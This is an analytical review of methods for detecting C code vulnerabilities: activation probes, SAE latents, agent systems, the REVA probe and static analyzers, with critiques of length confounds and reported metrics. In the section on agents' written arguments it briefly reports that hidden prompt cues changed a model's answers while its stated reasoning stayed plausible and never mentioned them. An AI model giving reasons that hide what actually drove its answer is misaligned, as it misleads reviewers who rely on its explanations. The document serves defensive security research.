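Cichoń and Dmitruk then trained linear probes on averaged activations from 67 models, using the same 1,000 pairs. At the best layer, the probes ranked 76 to 83% of pairs correctly. Cichoń and Dmitruk also asked six of the models whether each function has a vulnerability. Ranking by the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was correct for only 45 to 55% of pairs, and ranking by the written verdicts was correct for 50 to 57%, with ties counted as half.

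An activation oracle is an adapter that lets a model answer questions about activations inserted into it. On these six models, oracles asked about vulnerabilities ranked 43 to 52% of pairs correctly. They also hardly detected the patches. When asked whether the code ended with a bounds check or a null check, they gave "yes" a probability at most five percentage points higher for the patched version.

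The probes therefore used information that did not show up in the models' answers. But much simpler methods came close to the probes or beat them. A classifier on tf-idf word frequencies reached 0.73. Always choosing the shorter version as the vulnerable one reached 0.91 according to the main text and 0.875 according to the appendix. The appendix figure matches the number of pairs in which the patched version is longer, 875 of 1,000.

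Cichoń and Dmitruk divided the pairs into groups to check how far length explains the probes' success. The pairs in the table's last row also appear in the rows above.

| Pairs | Number | Probe | tf-idf |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.73 |
| Lengths differ by less than 5% | 564 | 0.72–0.83, median 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Lengths differ by 5 to 20% | 319 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.85 |
| Lengths differ by more | 117 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
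| Patch removed code | 125 | 0.41–0.64, median 0.55 | 0.45 |

On pairs whose lengths differ by less than 5%, the probes are well ahead of tf-idf. Cichoń and Dmitruk give length a score of 0.5 on these pairs and infer that the probes use content that length does not explain. But length can still distinguish the two versions of a function in such a pair. For example, if a fix adds a 15-token check to a 500-token function, the fixed version is only 3% longer, but the vulnerable version is still the shorter one.

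On the 564 pairs of similar length, picking the shorter version as the vulnerable one would be right at least 78% of the time, which equals the probes' median. The paper reports that the vulnerable version is longer in only 125 of all 1,000 pairs, so even if all 125 were among the 564, the patched version would be longer in the other 439. The minimum might shift a little if the paper's two checks measured length in different units, such as tokens and characters, but restricting the test to these pairs doesn't remove the influence of length.

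The 125 pairs in which the patch removed code are a better test, and the typical probe scores close to chance on them. A probe with an accuracy of 0.81 overall and 0.55 on these pairs must be right on about 85% of the pairs in which the patch added code. A detector that responded only to length would get all 125 wrong, but the probes get about half right, so length alone can't explain their results. They may respond partly to the kind of code that patches add, such as checks and early returns, and partly to something closer to the flaw.

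Cichoń and Dmitruk describe the probes' direction as following added code. They also acknowledge that they did not train a probe on length-matched pairs alone, or one on a network with random weights to test whether the signal depends on anything the model learned.

### Added code and the 87% direction

Melo and colleagues' direction may also respond to added code. Its ranking accuracy is 87 to 88%, and the patch made the function longer in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the pairs come from different datasets and Melo and colleagues don't report how often the fixed version is longer in theirs.

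Length was considered as an explanation because vulnerable functions in DeltaSecommits are 20% longer on average. That average doesn't rule out the possibility that the shorter function in a pair is usually the vulnerable one. In an invented set of ten pairs, nine vulnerable functions have 100 tokens each and their fixes add 10, while the tenth fix cuts a function from 1,500 tokens to 1,010. The vulnerable versions average 240 tokens and the fixed ones 200, so the vulnerable versions are 20% longer on average even though they are shorter in nine of the ten pairs.

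To control for function length, they used a regression to predict the activations from length, subtracted the prediction and trained the probes again. The best AUROC for each of the eight models was then between 0.64 and 0.66, almost unchanged. But they report only AUROC after the correction, not ranking accuracy.

The AUROC result is little evidence of how well a detector ranks a vulnerable function against its own fix. Functions range from a few lines to thousands, and a typical fix adds only a few lines, so the lengths of vulnerable and fixed functions overlap almost completely. A detector that scored functions by length alone could therefore have an AUROC near 0.5 and still rank 87% of pairs correctly. Removing the effect of length would not change that detector's AUROC, but it would make its ranking of pairs much worse.

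Melo and colleagues also describe recomputing the direction itself after correcting for length with separate regressions for vulnerable and fixed functions, but they report no figures for this. A standard regression with a constant term leaves residuals that average zero over the data used to fit it. Fitting one to each class would therefore make both class averages zero, and the difference between them, which defines the direction, would disappear. Either the correction worked differently or the new direction is noise.

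Pooling may link the direction to length more directly. Delisle and Tan found that a few huge activations account for almost all of the variance in Qwen 2.5 7B, and Melo and colleagues' plots of the ranking direction come from a version of this model. These activations typically occur at the first token. Suppose the first token has a value of 10,000 in one dimension and all other tokens are near zero there. The average is then about 100 for a function of 100 tokens and 91 for its fixed version of 110 tokens. A direction computed from these averages would mostly measure how short a function is. In the ten pairs above, it would point from fixed to vulnerable even though the vulnerable functions are longer on average. This is because short functions have the largest pooled values and so dominate the mean across functions.

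This would also fit their finding that the direction is almost identical from layer 3 to layer 23, with an average cosine similarity of 0.993, but unrelated to the one at layer 27. Huge activations usually appear in the early layers, stay nearly constant and fade at the end of the network. This explanation is conjecture, but it would be easy to check by leaving the first token out of the average.

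If the direction responds to added code, using it in code review would be risky, because programmers often introduce vulnerabilities by adding code. If a change added an unchecked `memcpy` to a working function, the direction might score the new version as safer.

### Classifiers that learned the opposite rule

Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, found that length can also lead a detector to score a fixed function as more likely to be vulnerable than the original. In PrimeVul's training data, 0.27% of the shortest functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest, so a classifier trained on all of this data learns to associate length with vulnerability. But the fixed version is longer in 81% of the training pairs, so ranking by length would get most pairs wrong.

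Bian and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, and all four ranked fewer than half of PrimeVul's 564 test pairs correctly. When the fix made a function more than 15% longer, CodeBERT's ranking accuracy fell to 26%. Always picking the shorter version as the vulnerable one would have been correct for at least 475 of the 564 pairs (84%).

They then separated the effect of length from that of content by adding harmless comments to the vulnerable versions where the fix would go. This makes a function longer without repairing it. For example, if a classifier gives the vulnerable version a probability of 0.40 and the fixed version 0.45, the vulnerable version might get 0.52 once comments make it as long as the fixed one. The extra length then raises the probability by 0.12, and the content of the fix lowers it by 0.07.

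Bian and colleagues ran this test on 133 pairs in which the fixed version was longer than the vulnerable one. Without padding, the four classifiers ranked 12 to 28% of these pairs correctly. The researchers then made the vulnerable version longer by adding twice as many comment tokens to it as the fix had added code tokens, and ranking accuracy rose to between 59% and 91%. Adding the same comments to both versions had no such effect.

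Cichoń and Dmitruk trained their probes only on pairs, in which the longer function is usually the fixed one. A detector can thus learn either rule from the same kind of code, depending on whether it is trained on pairs or on mostly unrelated safe functions.

Melo and colleagues suggest training detectors on comparisons, because the information seems easier to extract from pairs. Two studies from November 2026 tried this and got modest results. Bian and colleagues gave their classifier the function's length as a separate input and trained it to prefer the vulnerable version with that input held equal for both. For new code, they average its predictions over a fixed set of lengths. Ranking accuracy on PrimeVul rose to 59% overall and to 48% for fixes that lengthened the function by more than 15%. That is still far below the accuracy of picking the shorter version, but this classifier can't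 gain much from that rule.

*PatchCon* (Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse, 2026) trained CodeBERT to separate the representations of a vulnerable function and its fix. On pairs from the Linux kernel, PatchCon's pair-correct rate was 0.33, compared with 0.21 for the best existing classifier tested. Flagging functions at random, at any fixed rate, would average at most 0.25, so PatchCon does respond to differences between the versions. It could be responding to the flaw or to the code added by the fix, because its training pairs also included fixed versions.

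### Tests that could separate the explanations

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may capture code changes in general, because every vulnerable function in their data is the older version and every fixed one is the newer. They propose testing the direction on before-and-after pairs from refactoring, where programmers reorganize code without changing what it does. If it also ranked the older version above the newer one in 87% of refactorings, it would have nothing to do with security. They leave this test to future work because such data is scarce, and the C++ refactoring dataset they mention has only 16 examples.

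Other changes unrelated to security are easier to find. PatchDB, a dataset of C and C++ patches, has about 24,000 of them, according to *Just-in-Time Detection of Silent Security Patches* (2023). Not all are refactorings, and some may fix ordinary bugs, but they would give a baseline. The comparison should match security patches with non-security patches that add a similar amount of code. Otherwise, a difference between the two groups might only mean that security patches add code more often.

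The quickest test would be for Melo and colleagues to report ranking accuracy for pairs in which the fix made the function shorter, since these pairs are already in the data. If the direction represents risk, accuracy should stay near 87%. If it measures length, accuracy should fall close to zero. If it responds to typical security checks, accuracy should be somewhere in between, as it was for Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes.

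Such patches should not be hard to collect. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) counts frequent fix actions in C and C++ patches and lists about 210 that add a check before an operation and about 185 that remove one. Some of the removals may be part of fixes that replace one check with another, so the overall length would need checking too.

Bian and colleagues' code comments would also work as a test for probes, since they make the vulnerable version longer without adding a check. Adding a check that has no effect, such as a condition that is always false, would show whether a probe responds to any kind of check. Commits that introduce a vulnerability would provide another test, because the newer version is the vulnerable one and a direction that only tracks which version is newer would get these pairs wrong.

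### Latents for added checks

Neither study of C pairs tested SAE latents. Latents come from the same activations as the probes, so they could also mistake added code for a repaired flaw. A latent active on an `if` statement followed by an early return would separate many vulnerable functions from their fixes, and the selection rule in the Java study by Melo and colleagues would favour it.

The Java bugs have the same imbalance. According to *Dissection of a Bug Dataset* (2018), 118 of the 395 patches in Defects4J (30%) only add code. 95% of the patches remove at most six lines, and 95% add at most 19.

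A readable latent would at least make the problem easier to notice, as latents did with the shortcuts in text data. For `set_name`, a latent for early returns would be active on the added length check and inactive on the vulnerable version. It would also be inactive on a function that copies a fixed 16 bytes into a 32-byte field and needs no check.

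## Probes, static analyzers and agents on the same C functions

The studies of C pairs compared probes with prompts, word counts and function length, but not with static analyzers or agents on the same code. Lbath and Amini made that comparison in October 2026 with REVA (Real-time Vulnerability Analysis), a detector that applies a probe to a language model's activations. They tested REVA, three static analyzers and two agent systems, VulTriage and VulAgent, on PrimeVul's 435 test pairs. With the open model GLM-5.3-Flash, REVA labeled 60.0% of the 870 functions correctly, compared with 59.2% for VulTriage and 52.8% for VulAgent. The static analyzers scored about 51%.

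The results are preliminary and come from one dataset. The aim is a detector fast enough to screen each function as a coding agent writes it.

### From a function to a risk score

REVA scores a function in four steps:

1. It puts the function into a prompt with a threat model, any Semgrep findings, the places that call the function, the signatures of the functions it calls, and the types, macros and neighbouring functions in its file.
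2. The language model processes the prompt once, without writing an answer. The pass stops at the deepest of four evenly spaced layers, which lie between 38% and 85% of the model's depth.
3. REVA keeps only the activations of the function's own tokens. It normalizes each vector, reduces it to 1,024 numbers and joins the four layers, which gives 4,096 numbers per token.
4. An attention probe with eight heads turns these vectors into one score.

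The threat model is a text that language-model agents write once per project. It describes the software, the inputs an attacker controls and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts. It also covers the function's module, including its typical sinks and the checks that guard them. For `set_name`, it might state that names arrive over the network and that callers usually limit their length. The median prompt has 3,840 tokens, of which 601 are the function itself. Step 3 keeps only the function's tokens, but their activations can still carry information from earlier in the prompt.

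The attention probe of Kantamneni and colleagues had one head, with a vector q that weights the tokens and a vector v that scores them. EleutherAI's *attention probes* extended the design to several heads, each with its own q and v, and added up their scores. In a function with 601 tokens, mean pooling gives each token a weight of 0.17%. If one head's q · x is 6 higher for `memcpy` than for every other token, the head gives `memcpy` a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 600), or 40%.

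Eight such heads on 4,096 numbers would need about 66,000 weights. REVA's probe has about 570,000, so it presumably contains another trained layer, as do the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

Training uses PrimeVul's 3,789 training pairs and a loss with two terms. One penalizes wrong labels on single functions. The other penalizes the probe when a vulnerable function doesn't score above its fixed version. Lbath and Amini don't print the formula, but a common form is

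L = L_class + β · log(1 + exp(−(s_vulnerable − s_fixed))),

where s is a score and β sets the weight of the ranking term. The logarithm is 0.13 if the vulnerable version scores 2 higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. REVA uses the pairs only in training, and afterwards it scores each function alone.

### Two agent systems on the same models

*VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a language model three times per function. The first call suggests up to two possible weaknesses, which the system uses to look up descriptions and sample code in the CWE catalogue. The second summarizes what the function does. The third receives all of this, along with a plain-language account of the function's control and data flow, and classifies the function as vulnerable or not.

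*VulAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) imitates a human reviewer with about nine model calls per function. Specialized agents look for problems in areas such as memory, permissions and cryptography. Another agent turns each report into a hypothesis, such as "`len` may exceed 32", with a path from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation. Further agents look for code that contradicts the hypothesis or blocks the path, such as a caller that rejects long names.

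Lbath and Amini ran both systems' released code on the same three open models as REVA. Time is the median per function, and cost is per 1,000 functions.

| Detector and model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Pair-correct | Reversed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 60.0% | 40.0% | 22.3% | 2.3% | 1.33 s | $1.3 |
| REVA, Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% | 40.5% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0.88 s | $0.9 |
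| REVA, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 58.9% | 41.1% | 20.2% | 2.5% | 0.93 s | $0.9 |
| VulTriage, GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.2% | 46.0% | 26.0% | 7.6% | 362 s | $13.3 |
| VulTriage, Qwen3.8-27B | 53.9% | 75.4% | 16.1% | 8.3% | 564 s | $61.4 |
| VulTriage, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 53.6% | 75.6% | 14.0% | 6.9% | 108 s | $9.4 |
| VulAgent, GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.8% | 19.8% | 14.3% | 8.7% | 3,495 s | $97.8 |
| VulAgent, Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% | 32.2% | 20.2% | 11.3% | 5,614 s | $306.9 |
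| VulAgent, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 52.2% | 64.1% | 13.3% | 9.0% | 785 s | $62.6 |

REVA and VulTriage are about equally accurate with GLM-5.3-Flash (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −2.1 to +3.8 points). With the other two models, REVA leads both agent systems by 5 to 7 points, and those intervals exclude zero. Averaging over models would hide how much VulTriage's accuracy depends on the model. VulTriage might outperform REVA with a stronger model than these three.

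There is some evidence that the agents are more accurate with GPT-4o than with the open models. VulTriage's published accuracy with GPT-4o is 63.6%, higher than any REVA result, but Lbath and Amini could not reproduce it. VulAgent's published 58.4% with GPT-4o is also above its scores with the open models. Some of the agents' errors here occurred because a system returned no verdict, usually after its reasoning exceeded the token limit. Those functions counted as safe, which is correct half of the time, so these failures pull accuracy towards 50%.

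Lbath and Amini's claim that VulTriage is the state of the art is debatable. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* cites a multi-agent system that first writes a "behavioural contract" for the code. Its pair-correct rate on the same 435 pairs is 64%, which implies an accuracy of at least 64%. The comparison also leaves out *MetaVul* (2026), a single-agent detector that outperformed several multi-agent ones with GPT-4o.

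REVA's experiments didn't include fine-tuned classifiers either, but the *VulTriage* paper has results for four small ones on these pairs. Their accuracy was between 49.4% and 50.7%. CodeBERT, fine-tuned on pairs, flagged all 870 functions.

### Reading an accuracy of 60%

A detector that gives both versions of a function the same label is right about one of them. If C is the pair-correct rate and R the share of reversed pairs, then

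accuracy = C + (1 − C − R) / 2 = 0.5 + (C − R) / 2.

REVA with GLM-5.3-Flash labeled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and reversed the labels in 2.3%. Its accuracy on individual functions is therefore 0.5 + (0.223 − 0.023) / 2, or 60%. In the remaining three quarters of pairs, it gave both versions the same label. Coin flips would on average get 25% of pairs right and reverse another 25%.

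When REVA labeled the two versions in a pair differently, it flagged the vulnerable one 91% of the time, compared with 77% for VulTriage on the same model and 62% for VulAgent. Lbath and Amini take REVA's results on pairs as a sign that the probe captures the vulnerability itself, not surface features that both versions share. Shared features can't explain this success, but REVA could have learned that extra checks mean "fixed", because it trains on pairs and the fixed function is usually longer. Results for pairs in which the fix removed code would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report any.

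Lbath and Amini probably set REVA's threshold at the median score of the test functions. Accuracy and false positive rate add up to 100% in every REVA row of the table, and also for a fourth version, which combines two models and has an accuracy of 60.7%. On a balanced test set, this happens only when a detector flags exactly half of the functions, and a threshold chosen on older training data would be unlikely to do that four times. Using the median would rely on the fact that half of the test functions are vulnerable, which nobody can assume about new code.

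The benefit is probably small. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, moving the threshold by half a standard deviation lowers accuracy from 60% to about 59%. That would erase the lead over VulTriage with GLM-5.3-Flash, but not with the other models. Under the same assumption, REVA's AUROC is about 0.64, close to the best that Melo and colleagues found for simpler probes on other C pairs.

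REVA's F1 is 0.60, below the 0.667 that results from flagging every function. Its false positive rate of about 40% was measured only on functions that recently had a vulnerability, so its rate on ordinary safe functions could be quite different.

### What a second of screening leaves out

REVA's clearest advantage is speed. It takes about one second per function on an H200, a data-centre GPU, while the agents take between two minutes and an hour and a half. The agents' times are somewhat inflated because many requests ran in parallel, but the token counts also suggest that REVA is faster. VulAgent with GLM-5.3-Flash generated about 185,000 tokens per function, while REVA generates none.

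The costs are less comparable. Lbath and Amini price the agents at public API rates and REVA at $3.50 per hour for a rented GPU. REVA's published cost is this rent multiplied by its running time, so it excludes the agents that write the threat models. PrimeVul's pairs come from 651 projects, with about 14 functions per project, so writing the threat models could easily have cost more than scoring the functions. In a project with 50,000 functions, the threat model would cost much less per function.

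Like any probe, REVA can't use a model that is available only through an API.

### Why static analyzers land at chance

Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder had accuracies between 50.8% and 51.3%. With 870 functions, the margin of error is about three points, so these scores are consistent with guessing.

Flawfinder, Cppcheck and Semgrep can run on incomplete code, while Infer and CodeQL usually need more of the project. According to *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2025), Flawfinder searches for functions on a list of risky ones, while Cppcheck follows control flow and data flow. Semgrep matches patterns in source text.

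The `set_name` function shows two reasons for the low scores. First, a rule that flags every `memcpy` gives one right and one wrong answer per pair, because the copy is still there after the fix. Second, a more careful rule has to compare `len` with the size of `u->name`, but that size, 32 bytes, is given in the declaration of `struct user`, which is normally in another file. With only the function, an analyzer can't establish that the copy overflows and may raise no alarm on either version. *SPLASH* (2026) adds that, more generally, a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

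The first reason also applies to complete projects. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep on 20,000 vulnerable and fixed versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. They counted a version as flagged if a tool reported anything in the files the fix changed. AUROC was between 0.495 and 0.526 for all seven combinations of tool and release.

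Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable versions and 47.9% of the fixed ones. One rule, which matches any call to `memset`, produced 63% of Semgrep's findings, flagging 3,837 vulnerable and 3,932 fixed versions. Infer's 2024 release did best, flagging 10.2% of vulnerable versions and 5.1% of fixed ones.

In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL's 2024 release warned about a possible overflow in the test `if (unlikely(cl + c < cl))`. The developers fixed a different problem by rejecting empty Content-Length headers, so the same warning appeared in the fixed version, seven lines further down. It counted as a hit on the vulnerable version and a false alarm on the fixed one.

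Such a warning counts as a false alarm even if it points to another real defect. Accuracy on pairs therefore measures whether a tool's alarms disappear after one particular fix, whereas the 2022 study of C analyzers measured how many vulnerabilities each tool found in whole programs.

Accuracy also doesn't show how noisy a tool is. An analyzer that flags 2.6% of vulnerable functions and no fixed ones scores 51.3%, as does one that flags 52.6% of vulnerable functions and 50% of fixed ones. The first might be worth running on every commit, but the second would be useless. Lbath and Amini report only accuracy for the three analyzers, so readers can't distinguish these cases from their results.

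### Which parts of REVA matter

Lbath and Amini removed or replaced one part of REVA at a time to find out where its accuracy comes from. They ran most of these tests on PrimeVul's 480 validation pairs with Muse-Glimmer-30B.

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean pooling instead of attention | −4.2 points |
| One layer, no normalization or no ranking term | −0.4 to −1.5 points, not significant |
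| No repository context | −1.0 point, not significant |
| Function only | −1.9 points, not significant |

When asked a yes-or-no question on the same prompt, the three models were no more accurate than chance. On the test set, their answers were 7.4 to 8.7 points less accurate than the probe. As in Wiryadi's comparison, only the probe had learned from labels. A fairer test would have compared the probability of "yes" with a threshold tuned on the training functions.

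#### Attention and mean pooling

The 4.2-point gain from attention suggests that the useful signal is in a few tokens. Attention makes less difference on ordinary text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found only a small improvement over mean pooling in detecting conversations with serious consequences, where many tokens contribute to the answer. EleutherAI found that attention with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling, but one head had mixed results. A larger gain on code is plausible because a missing length check affects much less of the text than the subject of a conversation does.

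The attention weights might also show a reviewer which tokens the probe relied on most. On a set of short biographies, EleutherAI found that a probe gave the most weight to words related to gender, which suggested that it was using a shortcut. High weights on `return` statements in fixed functions would similarly support the suspicion that REVA detects added checks. However, the weights don't show which property of those tokens raised the score.

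#### Repository context

The weak effect of context is surprising, since many vulnerabilities depend on code outside the function. The 16% of training functions without repository data may have diluted the effect, and the benefit, which averages one point, may be larger for a few vulnerabilities. Lbath and Amini expect context to matter more for flaws that span several functions. On these pairs, though, a version of REVA without context would be nearly as accurate and considerably faster, since extracting the context takes 0.46 of the 0.93 seconds per function with Muse-Glimmer-30B.

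Other results on whether context helps are mixed. Wang and colleagues report that VulAgent correctly labeled 28.7% of the PrimeVul pairs that had context available and 17.5% of those that didn't. But the two groups contain different pairs, and one may be easier. They also ran VulAgent on SVEN with and without context, and adding context raised its pair-correct rate from 20.5% to 26.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 pairs, in which case the difference would be five pairs. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* found that unselected context often made fine-tuned models worse.

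Liu and Gao (2026) tested context more directly in *Trusting the Tool*. They wrote an analyzer that lists the checks protecting each sensitive operation, and added its findings to prompts about PrimeVul functions. True findings raised accuracy by only 2 points, with a confidence interval from −3 to +7. False findings claiming that a missing check was present reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 to 19 points in five models. An error in REVA's threat model, such as a guard that the module doesn't have, might lower the probe's score in a similar way, but the ablation didn't test this because it only removed context.

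#### New projects and newer code

REVA doesn't depend mainly on recognizing projects, since its accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points when cross-validation kept each project in a single fold. With GLM-5.3-Flash, accuracy fell further on the test set, to 60.0% from 66.2% in cross-validation. Lbath and Amini attribute this drop to the newer code in the test set, though unfamiliar projects may explain part of it. The choice of layers explains little, because choosing them on the training folds alone changed accuracy by less than half a point.

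Even the test functions are older than the 2026 language models, whose training data may include the fixes and the CVE reports. This could help both the agents and the probe. Lbath and Amini plan to test on vulnerabilities disclosed after each model's training ended.

The REVA experiments did not include an SAE, but their design would allow a direct comparison. One could replace the activations in step 3 with SAE latents from the same layers and keep the prompt, attention heads and loss unchanged.

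## What a latent-based detector could do in a code audit

A code audit is a systematic search for vulnerabilities in existing code. Suppose a team audits 1,000 functions, 22 of them vulnerable, the same share as in the PrimeVul test set that Shan and colleagues used. The table shows how many vulnerabilities each detector would find, and how many false alarms it would raise, at its published error rates. REVA's rates come from Lbath and Amini, and the others come from Shan and colleagues.

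| Detector | Vulnerabilities caught | False alarms | Alarms per vulnerability caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 13 | 391 | 31 |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B | 19 | 396 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 19 | 368 | 21 |
| Linear probe, CodeLlama-7B | 15 | 237 | 16 |
| Unsupervised SAE, CodeLlama-7B | 6 | 39 | 7 |
| SAGE, CodeLlama-7B | 7 | 33 | 6 |
| Flagging 40% at random | 9 | 391 | 45 |

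At 60% recall, REVA finds 13 of the 22 vulnerable functions, and at a 40% false positive rate, it wrongly flags 391 of the 978 others. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per function, checking REVA's alarms takes 67 hours and misses nine vulnerabilities. Checking SAGE's alarms takes less than seven hours and misses 15. Reading all 1,000 functions would take 167 hours.

The REVA row is not directly comparable with the others. Lbath and Amini counted false positives only on fixed versions of vulnerable functions, while most safe functions in Shan and colleagues' test never had a known flaw. REVA might flag fewer of those functions because they look less like vulnerable code, or more because it was trained only on pairs and may score any function without checks as risky. Running REVA on all 24,788 test functions would show which, and would cost about $32 in GPU rent plus the price of the threat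 models.

### What a reviewer receives with an alarm

Each kind of detector gives the reviewer something different to work with. For the vulnerable `set_name` function, the alarms might look like this:

| Detector | What comes with the alarm | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer | A rule, a CWE and the path from `len` to `memcpy` | Follow the path through the code |
| SAE latent | The tokens where the latent is active, and a short description | Look at other code that activates the latent |
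| Attention probe | A weight for each token, such as 40% on `memcpy` | Read the code around the heaviest tokens |
| Agent | A written argument, or a test that passes a `len` of 200 | Check each step, or run the test |

No published study appears to have tested whether SAE latents help people review code. Researchers usually measure whether a latent is interpretable. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), for example, an evaluator has to pick out the one text that does not activate a latent from several that do. A latent for joining strings could get a perfect score on this test but would not help a reviewer decide whether a particular joined string is a bug.

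The gap extends beyond SAEs. *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a literature review, found that only a few studies of learned detectors explicitly addressed interpretability. Explanations can also improve a detector's performance, but that is not evidence that they help a reader. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), VulnLens, a detector that takes written explanations as extra input, had an F1 of 77.2%, compared with 69.9% for a detector that received only code.

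The closest evidence on human readers is about static analyzers. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, tested SAFE, a code editor plugin in which a language model explains an analyzer's alarms. In the newest version, the model has to read the analyzer's rule and search the project before it answers. Twenty-four participants used both this version and the previous one. With the newest version, their odds of proposing a correct fix were 2.6 times higher, and they rated its usability 85.0 out of 100, compared with 77.3 for the previous version.

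But Johnson and colleagues found no clear difference in how accurately or quickly participants separated real alarms from false ones. They treat this result as uninformative because a study of 24 people could easily miss an effect. Trust did not rise either. In interviews, participants said they trusted their own reading of the code and valued the data-flow trace because it took them to the right place quickly.

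An earlier experiment by the same team shows why preference is a poor measure of usefulness. Twenty students and professionals judged alarms with a first prototype of the plugin and with Qodana, an ordinary static analysis tool. Thirteen preferred the prototype. Those who started with the prototype classified 52% of alarms correctly with it and 56% with Qodana, and those who started with Qodana classified 30% and 24% correctly. Neither difference was significant. The prototype also sometimes explained a false alarm as if it were a real vulnerability. A study of latents should therefore measure reviewers' decisions and include false alarms with plausible latent descriptions.

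A latent can mark `memcpy` as relevant, but unlike a data-flow trace, it doesn't show the path from the attacker's input to the copy. Readers need to know how taint analysis works to follow a trace, as *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A language model can translate the trace into plain text that readers can check against it, but a plain-text description of a latent offers no such check on the function under review.

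An agent's written argument can also mislead. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which hidden cues in a prompt changed a model's answers and lowered accuracy by up to 36%, while its stated reasoning remained plausible and never mentioned the cues. With a working test case, the reviewer doesn't have to trust the model's argument, because they can confirm directly that calling `set_name` with a `len` of 200 corrupts memory.

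### Explaining a missing check

Many C vulnerabilities consist of something absent, such as a length check, and an absent check has no tokens to highlight. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, argue that language models detect such flaws by absence. They studied Gemma 2 2B on 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul, looking for attention heads that behave differently on the two classes. (An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from some tokens to others.) They scored each head by

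I = (m_vulnerable − m_safe) + 0.5 · (H_safe − H_vulnerable),

where m is the head's average maximum attention weight and H is the average entropy of its attention, which is higher when the head spreads its attention over more tokens. A negative score means that the head focuses more sharply on safe code.

The five highest-ranked heads all had negative scores, between −0.41 and −0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them safety detectors and conclude that the model classifies code as vulnerable when these heads detect no familiar safe pattern. On this account, a head would focus on the length check in the repaired `set_name` and on nothing in particular in the vulnerable version. The explanation for flagging the vulnerable version would be that a head that often focuses on checks did not do so. The same would be true of a function that copies a fixed 16 bytes and needs no check, so the reviewer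 would still have to work out whether the code needs one.

The evidence for this account is weak because the heads' scores may reflect function length. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, its entropy is ln n. Its entropy would then be 1.1 higher on a vulnerable function three times as long as a safe one, which alone would contribute −0.55 to the score. Vulnerable functions in PrimeVul do tend to be longer, and Al Atiiq and colleagues do not mention matching the two groups for length. They also report far more active values for vulnerable functions (25,000 to 220,000) than for safe ones (5,000 to 15,000). A single activation vector in the model has only 2,304 numbers, so these counts presumably add up values over many tokens and also grow with length.

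They report a causal test for only one of the five heads, and its result also suggests that the head contributes more to "vulnerable" verdicts than to "safe" ones. If the head recognized safe code, switching it off should make the model call more safe functions vulnerable. Switching it off left 95% of the correct "safe" verdicts unchanged, but only 62% of the correct "vulnerable" ones. Removing all of layer 11 had a similar but larger effect, leaving 65% of the "safe" verdicts and 6% of the "vulnerable" ones unchanged.

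The difficulty of explaining an absence is not specific to this study. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes on C pairs performed well when a patch added code but close to chance when it removed code. Such a detector gives a lower score when code contains a check, so an alarm often means only that the usual checks are missing.

An internal explanation may also apply to just one model. In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and located the neurons involved in recognizing malicious Python packages. Each model represented the behaviour differently. A team that learned to interpret one model's alarms would probably have to start again after replacing the model.

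### How agents audit code in late 2026

By late 2026, AI companies and security firms were auditing large projects with agents that read code, form hypotheses, run programs and write reports. Anthropic began a large programme of this kind in April with its model Claude Mythos Preview. In the process described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file of constants gets a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. Agents then examine separate files in parallel, starting with the highest-rated.

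According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects by May, and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. About one in ten of the checked reports was false, compared with about four in five alarms for SAGE in the audit of 1,000 functions. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic counts reports rather than functions, and nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the model missed.

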